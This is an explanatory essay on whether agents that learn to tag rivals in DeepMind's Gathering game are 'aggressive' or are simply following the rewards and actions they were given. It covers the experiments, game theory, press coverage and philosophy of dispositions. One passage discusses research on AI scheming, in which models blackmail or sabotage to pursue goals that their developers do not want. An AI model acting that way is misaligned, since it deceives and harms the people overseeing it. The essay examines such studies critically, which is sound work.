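# Aggression in multi-agent reinforcement learning: disposition, or artifact of rewards and available actions

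## The experiments that led researchers to speak of aggression

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a larger total over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared world, so each agent's total depends partly on what the others do. Agents often learn to disable rivals or to take over a scarce resource. Some researchers call this behaviour aggressive, and journalists have used stronger words. Critics answer that the designers of these worlds chose both the rewards and the means of attack, and that the behaviour follows from those two choices.

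An agent's reward is the number it receives. Its policy is the rule it learns, which maps what it observes to an action or to a probability for each action. An affordance is an action that the environment makes available, such as firing a beam at another player. Designers set the rewards and affordances before training, and training produces the policy. Much of the argument about aggression is over how much is left to say about the policy after describing the rewards and affordances.

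The usual mathematical description of a shared world is the Markov game, which Michael Littman brought into the field in 1994. It is still in use: *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adopts it for language models in social settings. A Markov game has a set of possible states; in a grid world, a state records where every player and object is. At each step every player picks an action from its own list. The players' joint choice determines the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives a reward that depends on the state and on what everybody did. Where players see only part of the state, the game is partially observable. In the version that *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) sets out, each agent independently learns a policy that maximises its own long-run reward:

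$$V_i = \text{average of}\;\left(r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots\right)$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$, which depends on the state at that step and on the actions of all the players. The average is over everything that chance decides. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. The sum depends on the rival's actions but leaves out the rival's reward, so what the rival is able to do still affects the agent's total reward.

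### The Gathering experiment

Most of the vocabulary of aggression comes from one experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes Gathering, a two-dimensional grid world in which two players collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back a fixed number of frames after it is collected. Each player has eight actions: step forward, backward, left or right, rotate left or right, stand still, and fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits from the beam "tag" a player, removing it from the game for a set time. Tagging itself does not change either player's score.

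Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates, for every action open to the agent, how much discounted reward will follow. The networks were small even for 2017, with two hidden layers of 32 units. As input an agent had a colour picture of the squares around it, 16 deep and 21 wide, in which it appeared blue and its opponent red. After each step the training procedure nudges the estimate for the action just taken:

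$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \eta\left[r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The better-informed estimate is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much this difference changes the old estimate. In practice, the network learned from a continually refreshed store of about 100,000 recent experiences.

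The two agents learned independently. Each treated the other as part of the environment and did not reason about what the other was learning. They also had no short-term memory, so they could not infer each other's intent, as the lead author, Joel Leibo, told Bloomberg (story carried by TechCentral as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*).

Training ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. To make the agents explore, Leibo and colleagues had them act at random all of the time at first and a tenth of the time by the end. An untrained agent therefore fires its beam on about one step in eight, at no particular target, and training then raises or lowers that rate.

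An agent can learn to fire its beam even though firing brings no reward. A second hit leads to a state in which the rival is gone and the agent can take every apple. The update rule passes the value of that state back to the action that led there, and over many repetitions the network's estimate of the value of firing rises above its estimate for walking whenever a rival stands in the line of the beam. As a hypothetical example of when this should happen, suppose a patch yields one apple every ten steps and two agents split the harvest evenly. Over 50 steps, each collects 2.5 apples. An agent that removes its rival for those 50 steps collects all 5, so it ends up with more apples if it missed fewer than 2.5 while aiming. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, it gains nothing by removing the rival.

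Leibo and colleagues varied the two quantities on which this arithmetic depends. One was the time an apple takes to grow back, their measure of abundance. The other was the length of a tagged player's removal, which they called the "conflict-cost". The name can mislead, because the cost falls on the player who is hit, while a longer removal gives the player who fires more time alone with the apples. The agents fired more when apples were scarcer and when removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, it nearly always raised it.

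This is a solid finding about incentives, and the payoffs would lead anyone to expect it. It is harder to explain how researchers came to call a rate of beam use "aggression".

### How beam use became "aggressiveness"

Social scientists usually study such conflicts with matrix games, in which each player makes a single choice between "cooperate" and "defect". Gathering has neither action. A player walks, turns, collects and sometimes fires, and whether this counts as cooperation depends on the pattern over hundreds of steps. Leibo and colleagues concluded that cooperativeness is a property of policies rather than single actions, so they needed a number they could compute for a whole policy.

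The researchers chose the beam-use rate as their measure of aggressiveness. This is the number of beam actions divided by the time during which both players were in the game, so that a long removal doesn't lower the rate. They reasoned that a defecting policy in Gathering is intuitively an aggressive one, which makes frequent attempts to tag the rival, while a cooperative policy makes none. The rest of the paper, including its graph labels, treats "aggressiveness" and "beam-use rate" as the same quantity.

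The formal definition uses two thresholds to classify policies by their aggressiveness, which is a continuous rate. The researcher chooses a lower threshold $\alpha_c$ and an upper threshold $\alpha_d$, since the game does not determine either value. A policy $\pi$ with aggressiveness $\alpha(\pi)$ counts as cooperating if $\alpha(\pi) < \alpha_c$, as defecting if $\alpha(\pi) > \alpha_d$, and as neither if it falls in between. In their analysis of Gathering, Leibo and colleagues instead sorted policies by the worlds they came from. Policies from worlds with many apples and short removals represented cooperation, and those from worlds with few apples and long removals represented defection.

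These choices are reasonable for a model, but coarse. The rate counts every shot, whether it hits or misses. A still image in the paper shows the blue player aiming its beam at the spot where the apples grow back while the red player is still on its way there. Each shot blue fires at that spot adds to its measured aggressiveness, even if red never walks into the beam. More important for the dispute, "scarcity makes agents aggressive" means, in this experiment, only that scarcity raises the beam-use rate, and any stronger claim needs further evidence.

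### Greed and fear as inequalities

Leibo and colleagues also wrote of "greed" and "fear", and here the words have an exact meaning that they took over from game theory. A matrix game for two players has four possible payoffs. $R$ is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and $P$ the punishment each gets when both defect. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets the temptation payoff $T$ and the cooperator the sucker's payoff $S$. The game is a social dilemma when all of the following hold:

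1. $R > P$: both cooperating beats both defecting.
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. $2R > T + S$: two cooperators earn more between them than an exploiter and a victim do.
4. $T > R$ (greed), or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma that Leibo and colleagues give as an example has these payoffs for the player who chooses the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
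|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $R = 3$ | $S = 0$ |
| **Defect** | $T = 4$ | $P = 1$ |

The first three conditions hold, since 3 exceeds 1, 3 exceeds 0, and 6 exceeds 4. Greed is present because a player facing a cooperator gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Fear is also present because a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore the best response (the choice that earns the most given what the other player does) to either move. If both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Other dilemmas have only one of these pressures. Chicken, with $T = 4$, $R = 3$, $S = 1$ and $P = 0$, has greed but no fear, since a player facing a defector earns more by cooperating. Stag Hunt, with $R = 4$, $T = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$, has fear but no greed.

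Greed in this sense is the difference $T - R$, and fear is the difference $P - S$. Both depend only on the payoffs, so they are the same whoever plays. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses the two words only for payoff differences and disclaims any reference to thought or emotion. According to *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, strategies in classical two-player dilemmas are named after the way human players would describe their own behaviour, which is why the terms sound like everyday language.

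Gathering has no such table, so Leibo and colleagues estimated one from play. They took trained policies from the cooperating and defecting sets, paired them for an episode, and recorded how many apples each player collected. Two cooperators gave a sample of $R$, two defectors a sample of $P$, and a mixed pair one sample each of $T$ and $S$. They repeated the matches until the averages settled, and did this for each combination of apple growth and removal time. The resulting empirical payoff matrix shows what would happen if players made a single choice between two already trained policies. They called a Markov game a sequential social dilemma if its matrix met the four conditions.

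Not every version of Gathering met the conditions. Most of those that did were prisoner's dilemmas, with both greed and fear present. Greed was present because a shooter that met a peaceful policy removed it and took all the apples. Fear was present because a policy facing a shooter did better by shooting too. Two shooters tended to take turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful policy facing a shooter had none.

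The matrix describes a set of policies together with an environment. Changing the growth rate of the apples changes $T - R$ even when the same policies are matched, so the greed that Leibo and colleagues measured cannot be a trait of an agent. The beam-use rate, however, does belong to a policy, and the matching procedure assumes that a policy trained where apples are scarce will still act as the defector in another environment. The experiment therefore gives some support to both critics and defenders of the word "aggressive".

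### From the paper to the headlines

Leibo and colleagues wanted a better model of social dilemmas, one in which cooperating and defecting are skills that take time to learn. They asked what social effects emerge when every agent follows a given learning rule, not whether AI is dangerous. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a blog post for general readers, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) compared the trained agents to "homo economicus", the perfectly self-interested person of economic theory, and hoped that such models would let researchers try out policies for the economy, traffic or the environment in simulation. In the paper itself, they note that the agents have no internal variables that correspond directly to trust, emotion or the other factors psychologists use to explain human cooperation, and they limit the model to whatever part of cooperation arises by habit.

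Press reports focused instead on the agents' psychology. Gizmodo ran the most lurid headline, *Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful*. HuffPost UK, in *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants*, promised an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines. Quartz, in *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful*, likened the agents to a competitive person about to lose and connected the result with human emotional responses. It also misreported 40 million training steps as 40 million rounds of the game, overstating the number of rounds by a factor of about a thousand. ScienceAlert opened with Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and told readers that DeepMind turns to aggressive strategies when it "feels like it's about to lose".

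An agent in Gathering could not be trying to avoid defeat, because nothing in its training defined defeat. The game has no winner. Each agent is rewarded for the apples it collects, regardless of how many its rival has, and its input is a picture of nearby squares.

The journalists took their wording from the study. Leibo and colleagues wrote that policies from scarce or high-conflict-cost worlds were "highly aggressive", and a later, calmer IFLScience article traced the headlines to the study's description of policies as aggressive. The paper uses the adjective for policies, in a context where it means a high beam-use rate, but the headlines applied it to "Google's AI", as though a single system had revealed its temperament. ScienceAlert and HuffPost UK also ran a sentence from the paper about the "greed motivation" straight after an interview quotation, so that it reads as Leibo's spoken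 comment on what the agents wanted. In the paper, the sentence explains why $T$ is larger than $R$. Still, "motivation" is the paper's own word, so taking it at face value was not careless.

Other reporters stayed closer to the experiment. Engadget, in *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017), stressed that the rules of the game shape what the agents do, and described a second game in the same paper, Wolfpack, in which agents learned to hunt together. The Bloomberg story talked of robot overlords, but it also reported Leibo's view that cooperation or competition depends strongly on the environment. In *Fortune*, Morris (2017), in *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, concluded more broadly that smart robots have "no inherent hesitation to harm one another" in pursuit of their goals. This is a better reading than talk of killer instinct, because an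 agent can lack restraint without wishing to do harm. But Morris also extended the conclusion to humans who get in the way, which goes beyond the evidence because the agents never interacted with humans. Morris also doubted the comparison with homo economicus, arguing that real people are not so consistently rational, and noted that designers could give future systems rules that override the pursuit of reward.

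The sharpest replies denied that there was anything to explain. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, asked what the experiment tells us and answered "nothing at all". A program that plays a game in which shooting is allowed and useful will shoot, Loukides argued, and anyone who dislikes the result should not give it a gun. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2017), in *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, a blog post from Utrecht University, made the same point with some impatience: of course it all depends on the game. (The post swaps the results of Gathering and Wolfpack, but the argument does not suffer.)

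Loukides and the Utrecht blog take what can be called the artifact view, that rewards and available actions fully explain the beam use and the word "aggression" adds nothing. On the disposition view, whatever caused training to go as it did, it can produce a policy that really tends to act against rivals, and "aggressive" may then be the correct word for that policy.

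## The case that rewards and available actions explain the behaviour

Loukides supports the artifact view. Nothing in the training of an agent in Gathering penalises firing the beam, so Loukides sees no reason why the agent should refuse to shoot or work out for itself Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Loukides thinks it would hesitate only if somebody had programmed it with "some sort of guilt module", and knows of no such module. Taking the beam away would stop the shooting, but Loukides finds that result as uninteresting as the shooting itself.

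The Utrecht writer at Responsible Intelligent Systems had run the same kind of experiment with a master's student, and was mainly surprised that DeepMind's researchers seemed surprised. The writer also argued that an agent that learns to cooperate has not acquired compassion or morality, and that for now one can say only that it "optimises a function". Treating aggression and cooperation alike is a strength of this view. Anyone who reads malice into the agents' use of the beam should also read kindness into their peaceful apple-picking when apples are plentiful, which few people are tempted to do.

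The view also implies that someone who knows the rewards and the available actions should be able to predict when agents will attack, without knowing anything about their character.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers, much simpler than the real game, gives an idea of how well this works. Suppose a patch yields $\lambda$ apples per step and one agent can pick at most $c$ apples per step. Two peaceful agents share the patch, so each gets $\min(c, \lambda/2)$ per step. An agent alone gets $\min(c, \lambda)$. Tagging the rival takes $k$ steps of chasing and aiming, during which the attacker picks nothing, and it removes the rival for $T$ steps. Compared with staying peaceful, the attacker gains

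$$G = T\left[\min(c,\lambda) - \min(c,\lambda/2)\right] - k\,\min(c,\lambda/2).$$

The bracket is the number of extra apples per step that the attacker picks while alone. The last term is the harvest it gives up while aiming. With $c = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, the results are:

| Apples per step ($\lambda$) | Steps removed ($T$) | Share in peace | Harvest alone | Gain from tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
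| 0.1 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | +0.75 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +3.75 |
| 1.2 | any | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 |

If one agent could pick everything the patch yields ($\lambda \le c$), the formula reduces to $(\lambda/2)(T-k)$, and tagging gains apples whenever the removal lasts longer than the aiming. If the patch yields enough for both agents to pick at full speed ($\lambda \ge 2c$), the rival takes nothing that the agent could have picked, so aiming only loses apples, however long the removal lasts. Between these limits, and with $T$ greater than $k$, tagging is worthwhile as long as $\lambda < 2cT/(T+k)$. That threshold is about 0.71 apples per step for a removal of 25 steps and 0.83 for 50, so longer removals make tagging worthwhile at higher yields. Leibo and colleagues found the same pattern in Gathering.

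These sums treat an apple 30 steps away as equal to an apple now, whereas the agents in Gathering discounted later rewards. In the scarce case ($\lambda \le c$), an attacker gives up $\lambda/2$ per step for $k$ steps and then collects an extra $\lambda/2$ per step for $T$ steps. The factor $\lambda/2$ cancels, and with a discount factor $\gamma$ tagging pays if

$$\gamma^k\,(1-\gamma^T) > 1-\gamma^k.$$

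The left side is the extra apples and the right side is the apples lost while aiming. With $k = 10$ and $T = 25$ as before, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the default in the DeepMind experiments, the left side is about 0.20 and the right side about 0.10, so tagging raises the agent's discounted return. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the left side is about 0.32 and the right side about 0.65, so tagging lowers it. A longer removal wouldn't change this, because the left side can never exceed $\gamma^k$, about 0.35. An agent that discounts this steeply should leave its rival alone where a more patient agent would attack, even though the apples and the beam are the same.

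The calculation leaves out retaliation, among other things. Suppose two agents take turns, each spending 10 steps aiming and then removing the other for 25, and neither picks apples during the aiming. At $\lambda = 0.1$, each collects 2.5 apples in 70 steps, compared with 3.5 if neither had attacked. Shooting back can still be the better reply because of fear, in the game-theoretic sense of $P > S$, so both can end up in a fight that leaves them with fewer apples.

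The formula also predicts that the gain from a tag shrinks as apples become very scarce, from 3.75 at $\lambda = 0.5$ to 0.75 at $\lambda = 0.1$, but the agents in Gathering fired more as scarcity grew. The mismatch probably arises because the formula counts every step the attacker spends aiming as a loss. In Gathering, an agent with no apple within reach loses nothing by aiming, and this happens often when apples grow back slowly. The formula also assumes a steady flow of apples, but an apple in Gathering starts to grow back only after an agent has picked it.

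A more detailed model could fix these faults, and a supporter of the artifact view would expect the fixes to improve the fit. A harder problem is that a payoff calculation gives the value of a successful attack, but an agent has to learn how to attack before it can benefit from it.

### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also kept the games the same and changed the learners. Agents that discounted the future less fired more in Gathering, as the calculation would suggest. The researchers' explanation is that tagging brings only a delayed reward, the apples picked later without interference. When apples were extremely abundant, even the patient agents did not learn to attack. They could not pick the apples as fast as they grew back, as in the last row of the table.

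Patience can also make agents more cooperative. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports that most of the language models tested in a repeated donation game cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99, especially those built for step-by-step reasoning. In this game, a player can give up some reward to give another player a larger benefit, which can bring help later. In Gathering, attacking is the action that gives up immediate reward for later gain. A patient learner should favour whichever action brings more reward later, and the game determines whether that action is generous or aggressive.

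The second game in the DeepMind study, Wolfpack, complicates this account. Two agents, the wolves, chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. A capture with only one wolf in the radius is worth $r_{\text{lone}}$, and a capture with both is worth $r_{\text{team}}$ to each of them. The team reward is larger to represent the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Leibo and colleagues measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves per capture, so the score is 0 if both wolves are within the radius at every capture and 1 if every capture is a solo one.

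The wolves hunted together more when the team bonus or the capture radius was larger. They learned two ways to do this: meeting first and then chasing the prey together, or having one wolf find the prey and wait for the other. No wolf can injure its partner, and a wolf that "defects" just hunts alone, so defection should not be treated as the same thing as aggression.

Changing the learners had these effects in the two games:

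| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Less discounting of later rewards | More beam use | More lone captures |
| Larger store of past experience | Less beam use | Fewer lone captures |
| Larger neural network | More beam use | Fewer lone captures |

In Wolfpack, patient agents, which discount future rewards less, defected more. This is puzzling because waiting for a partner means accepting a later reward for its larger size, and one would expect patient agents to be better at that. Leibo and colleagues offer an explanation of the discounting effect only for Gathering, and Wolfpack's payoffs don't make the result obvious.

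Leibo and colleagues compared a store of past experience of the usual size with one ten times as large. A larger store contains more examples of the other agent's behaviour. In Gathering, according to the researchers, these examples help an agent dodge the beam more than they help it aim, so firing becomes less rewarding. In Wolfpack, they help the wolves coordinate.

Network size attracted the most attention, because Leibo and colleagues suggested that one might interpret it as cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks fired more at every level of scarcity the researchers tried. Quartz reported that more intelligent networks become aggressive more quickly where aggression is rewarded, and asked whether intelligence and aggression are linked.

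The DeepMind researchers' explanation was that larger networks are better able to learn whichever policy is harder. In Gathering, attacking is harder than picking apples. An agent can pick apples well while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to track a moving target, line up the beam and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it takes coordination, so the larger networks cooperated more. Leibo and colleagues wrote in their blog post that greater capacity may lead to more cooperation or to less, depending on the situation.

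This is enough to reject "smarter means more aggressive" as a general rule, but two games with such small networks can't establish the opposite rule. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found a comparable reversal that depended on how much of a shared resource was available. In each round, seven agents running small language models each tried to use the resource or held back, and too many attempts overloaded it. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, groups that combined different models with a simple form of reinforcement learning overloaded it more often than identical agents making independent random choices. When capacity was plentiful, the more sophisticated groups did better. The parallel is loose, because Johnson's agents could not attack each other and their sophistication was not a matter of network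 size.

These results support the artifact view over the newspapers' account, but they are also evidence against the simplest version of the artifact view, in which rewards and available actions explain all of the behaviour. Small and large networks used the beam at different rates even though the apples, the beam and the removal time were the same for both, so rewards and available actions cannot explain the difference. The Utrecht slogan that it all depends on the game is therefore too strong, since some of the behaviour depends on the learner. The Utrecht writer also thought it "fairly obvious" from the rules why the agents cooperate more in one game than in the other, yet swapped the two results, which suggests that the outcome is harder to predict than it seems in hindsight.

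A supporter of the artifact view can correctly reply that DeepMind's staff also chose the network, the store of experience and the discount factor, so design explains everything. But every trained system's behaviour follows from its design, its training and some chance, including behaviour that anyone would describe with an ordinary word such as "skilful". If the artifact view covers all of training, it gives no particular reason to avoid the word "aggressive".

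### The charge of anthropomorphism

A separate objection to the word "aggression" predates deep learning. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", grand names for parts of programs. His example, quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott objects that this name assumes what the researcher needs to show, and may mislead many people, the researcher most of all. He suggests renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, which shares its title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do, rather than what it does.

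If we apply McDermott's test to Gathering and rename "aggressiveness" as G0034, the main result becomes "scarcity raises G0034". The experimental finding is unchanged, but the new name no longer suggests that a policy with a high G0034 would also block its rival's path, or find another way to remove its rival if it had no beam. Leibo and colleagues did not test that, so a reader who expects it because of the word alone has no evidence for it from the experiment.

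The programmers McDermott described named a component after an ability they hoped it had, whereas the DeepMind researchers named a measurement after something that happens on the screen, where one player fires at another and the other disappears. "Aggressiveness" may imply too much, but it describes the observed events much better than "UNDERSTAND" described a loop in a 1970s program.

Mitchell argues that such names also affect how broad people think a machine's abilities are. A benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its title can lead to headlines claiming that computers read better than humans, although it tests only a narrow version of the skill. Mitchell thinks this vocabulary can mislead the public and the press, and can unconsciously shape the views of experts even if they regard it as shorthand. The word "aggressive" carries the same risk because it refers to a single action in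 Gathering but, when applied to a person, suggests conduct that would show up at work, in traffic and at home.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe the mechanism more exactly. In what they call a suggestive definition, a researcher gives an everyday word a technical meaning, and its everyday connotations carry over without any argument for them. Their examples include techniques named "curiosity" and "fear". Once such a term is established, later authors confuse readers whether they adopt it or replace it. Lipton and Steinhardt do not object to all such language, since a properly qualified comparison with human psychology can be a source of ideas. The DeepMind paper does fairly well by that standard, although it does not repeat its qualifications everywhere it describes behaviour as aggressive.

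People readily see aggression in moving shapes. For *A Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, and asked 36 students to describe the shapes' personalities. According to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, 35 of them thought the large triangle was mean, using adjectives such as "aggressive", "belligerent" and "bad-tempered". Asking about personalities invited such answers, but the agreement is still striking. Gathering, in which coloured squares chase and shoot each other, resembles this film.

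An observer's impression is therefore poor evidence about what produces the movement. But Gathering differs from Heider and Simmel's cartoon. They moved the cardboard shapes themselves, so nothing in the triangle produced its movement. In Gathering, a learned policy selects each action from what the agent observes, and the same policy can be used against a new rival or on a new map. Something in the agent therefore helps produce its behaviour, whatever the right word for it is.

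There is some evidence against Mitchell's worry about the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, most of whom had read neutral explanatory texts about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these texts used human-like language, and half had the same content without it. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether AI is good for society. The wording had little or no effect on their answers. A separate group read articles that warned of AI catastrophe, and their opinions shifted.

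The experiment measured the effect of a single sitting, so it doesn't show what years of such language might do. The 2017 articles about killer instinct and robot overlords resemble the catastrophe texts more than the neutral ones. This suggests that if the articles alarmed anybody, the threat they described may have contributed more than the word "aggressive". The case against the word then rests mainly on accuracy, and less on any proven effect on readers.

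Researchers have since made the same argument about much more capable systems. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticised research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers do not want. They object that many experimenters construct a fictional scenario in which blackmail or sabotage serves the goal they have set, and then describe a model that does either as "willing" to do harm. Such an experiment can demonstrate a capability but gives little information about propensity, the tendency to act this way without such prompting. Loukides's complaint about giving an agent a gun is an earlier, blunter form of this objection.

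Gathering stands up rather well to the criticism that Summerfield and colleagues make of research on AI scheming. In the blackmail study they discuss, the experimenters wrote the story to close off other ways of reaching the goal. An agent in Gathering can always score by picking apples, and it is not prompted to win at all costs. Leibo and colleagues also varied apple growth and removal time, which gave them the kind of controlled comparison that Summerfield's group finds missing in much of the scheming literature. The comparison does not show what an agent would do outside the range that Leibo and colleagues tested.

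### What a training history leaves open

Summerfield and colleagues also describe a case that seems at first to support explaining behaviour by reward. In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had trained a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, came to doubt it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that mostly repeated a request for an orange. Terrace asked whether the apes had just learned that signing rapidly brings food and tickles sooner, and research on ape language soon lost its funding.

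Terrace's method is relevant to aggression because he examined what Nim had learned before rejecting the claim about language. He recorded Nim's sessions, counted the signs and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting them and that the sequences lacked the structure of sentences. Pointing out that the trainers rewarded the signs would not have been enough, because a reward can teach an animal a real skill. Loukides and the Utrecht writer conclude from the rewards alone that there is nothing more to say about the agent.

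Rewards can explain why an agent attacks its rivals without showing that it has no tendency to attack them. Suppose training made an agent fire because firing led to more apples. This explains how the agent came to have its policy, but training may have instilled a tendency to attack rivals in the process. Similarly, a dog may learn to snap because snapping keeps other dogs away from its bowl. Its owner can explain the snapping that way and still warn visitors that the dog is aggressive around food. If a reward history were enough to rule out calling the agent aggressive, it would also rule out calling the dog aggressive, and an explanation by natural selection would do the same for every wild animal that fights over food or territory.

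Biologists commonly avoid this confusion by separating four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, drew these distinctions, and *Concept 1*, a web page on machine behaviour from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, applies them to machines. In Gathering, the training history explains how the behaviour developed, and the payoff calculation explains its function. Neither explains the mechanism, which is what the trained network responds to when the agent fires. It may respond to a rival near the apples, to any red shape, or to the place where apples grow back, whether or not anyone is there. All three responses could earn high rewards in training, but only some of them resemble an attack on a rival.

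A supporter of the artifact view can point to limits in the comparison with animals. People call a dog aggressive after seeing it growl, lunge and bite on different occasions, often with different targets. The agents in Gathering have only one kind of attack in one kind of world, so the description may be justified for the dog but not for the agent. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend separating observed performance from claims about the capacities behind it, and settling those claims one capacity at a time. By that standard, the rate of beam use is not enough to establish that a policy is aggressive, although the reward history does not rule it out.

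Loukides comes close to conceding this. He thinks the only interesting question such a game might answer is whether AI systems are more or less willing than humans to pull the trigger. He bets that humans are more willing, because they also shoot by reflex, out of fear, or for fun, while a computer shoots only as part of an efficient strategy. But if a person and a program play the same game for the same apples, the payoffs cannot explain a difference in how readily they fire, so the difference has to come from the players.

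A program may also shoot when shooting is inefficient. Leibo and colleagues point out that their learning method belongs to a class that researchers consider a leading theory of how animals form habits, and habits tend to outlast the conditions that produced them. Suppose an agent trained where apples are scarce moves to a world with plenty for everyone and keeps shooting. The new world's payoffs cannot explain this. A supporter of the artifact view would have to appeal to the old world's payoffs, which now affect the agent's behaviour only through the policy it learned there.

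## The case that a trained policy can have an aggressive disposition

The disposition view claims that a trained policy can have dispositions, and that "aggressive" is sometimes the right name for one. For example, if an agent keeps shooting after it moves to a world full of apples, philosophers would call the tendency it carried over from the old world a disposition. A glass is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard, because "fragile" describes what the glass would do if somebody struck it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), dispositions are puzzling because two things can differ in fragility although neither of them ever breaks.

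### From a fragile glass to a trained network

On the simplest account, an object has a disposition to respond to a stimulus $s$ with $r$ exactly when it would do $r$ if $s$ happened to it. The philosopher David Lewis (1997) states this account in *Finkish Dispositions* and then rejects it. In Gathering, $s$ could be a rival standing in the line of the beam, and $r$ could be firing. The account is easier to apply to a policy than to a glass, because a glass breaks only once, while a researcher can show a network the same picture a thousand times and record its choice each time.

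A standard objection to the simple account is that a fragile glass in thick packing material doesn't break when struck, so the account classes it as not fragile. Most people would say the glass is still fragile and the padding protects it. Philosophers say that the padding "masks" the disposition. A designer could mask a policy's tendency to shoot in the same way, by disconnecting the beam and changing nothing else. The network would still choose "fire" whenever a rival stood in line, but nothing would happen on the screen. Taking away the gun, as Loukides suggests, would prevent the harm here without changing the policy.

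Another objection, which Lewis credits to the philosopher C. B. Martin, is that a test can change the thing being tested. In Lewis's example, a sorcerer stands ready to toughen a fragile glass the moment anything strikes it, so the glass is fragile but would not break if struck. The same problem arises if training continues while researchers try an agent in a new world, because the agent may lose a tendency it had or gain one it lacked. A test of what the agent would do therefore has to hold its weights (the numbers in the network that training adjusts) fixed, or at least record its first reactions before the weights change.

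*Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* reports that most philosophers now think the simple account is false. Lewis repairs it by requiring the object to have some internal property, the causal basis of the disposition, that would combine with the stimulus to produce the response if the object kept that property for long enough. In a glass, the causal basis is how the atoms hold together, and in a policy it is the weights.

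This account applies however the causal basis arose, so it is consistent with the earlier point about the dog that learned to snap over its food. Lewis points out that people make and unmake dispositions all the time: glassblowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, and a run of annoyances can make a man irascible.

The artifact view still has some support here, because whether a policy attacks depends partly on its environment. Lewis holds that dispositions belong to the object itself, so two exact duplicates have the same dispositions if the same laws of nature apply to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an apparent exception, the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's key, which would lose its disposition to open his front door if somebody changed the lock. Attacking is similar. If a designer changed the beam action so that it watered the apples, the same network with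 the same weights would help both players. The network on its own has a disposition to produce a certain output when it receives a certain picture, and whether this is an attack depends on what the output does in the environment. But whether a person shoots someone by moving a finger also depends on the gun, and few people would conclude from this that the person cannot be aggressive.

### Three claims in one word

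Calling a policy aggressive may mean that it tends to act aggressively in the situations in which it trained, and perhaps nowhere else. A stronger claim is that it has a general tendency to act against rivals across situations that differ in payoffs, means of attack and appearance. The word can also imply a motive, meaning that an internal representation of outdoing or harming rivals guides the policy's choice of action.

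A policy can have a general tendency to attack without a motive, or the reverse. Training might give it many unrelated reactions that make it attack in many different games. Another policy might have a motive in one game, where its network represents its rival's defeat, but fail to recognise a rival in the next.

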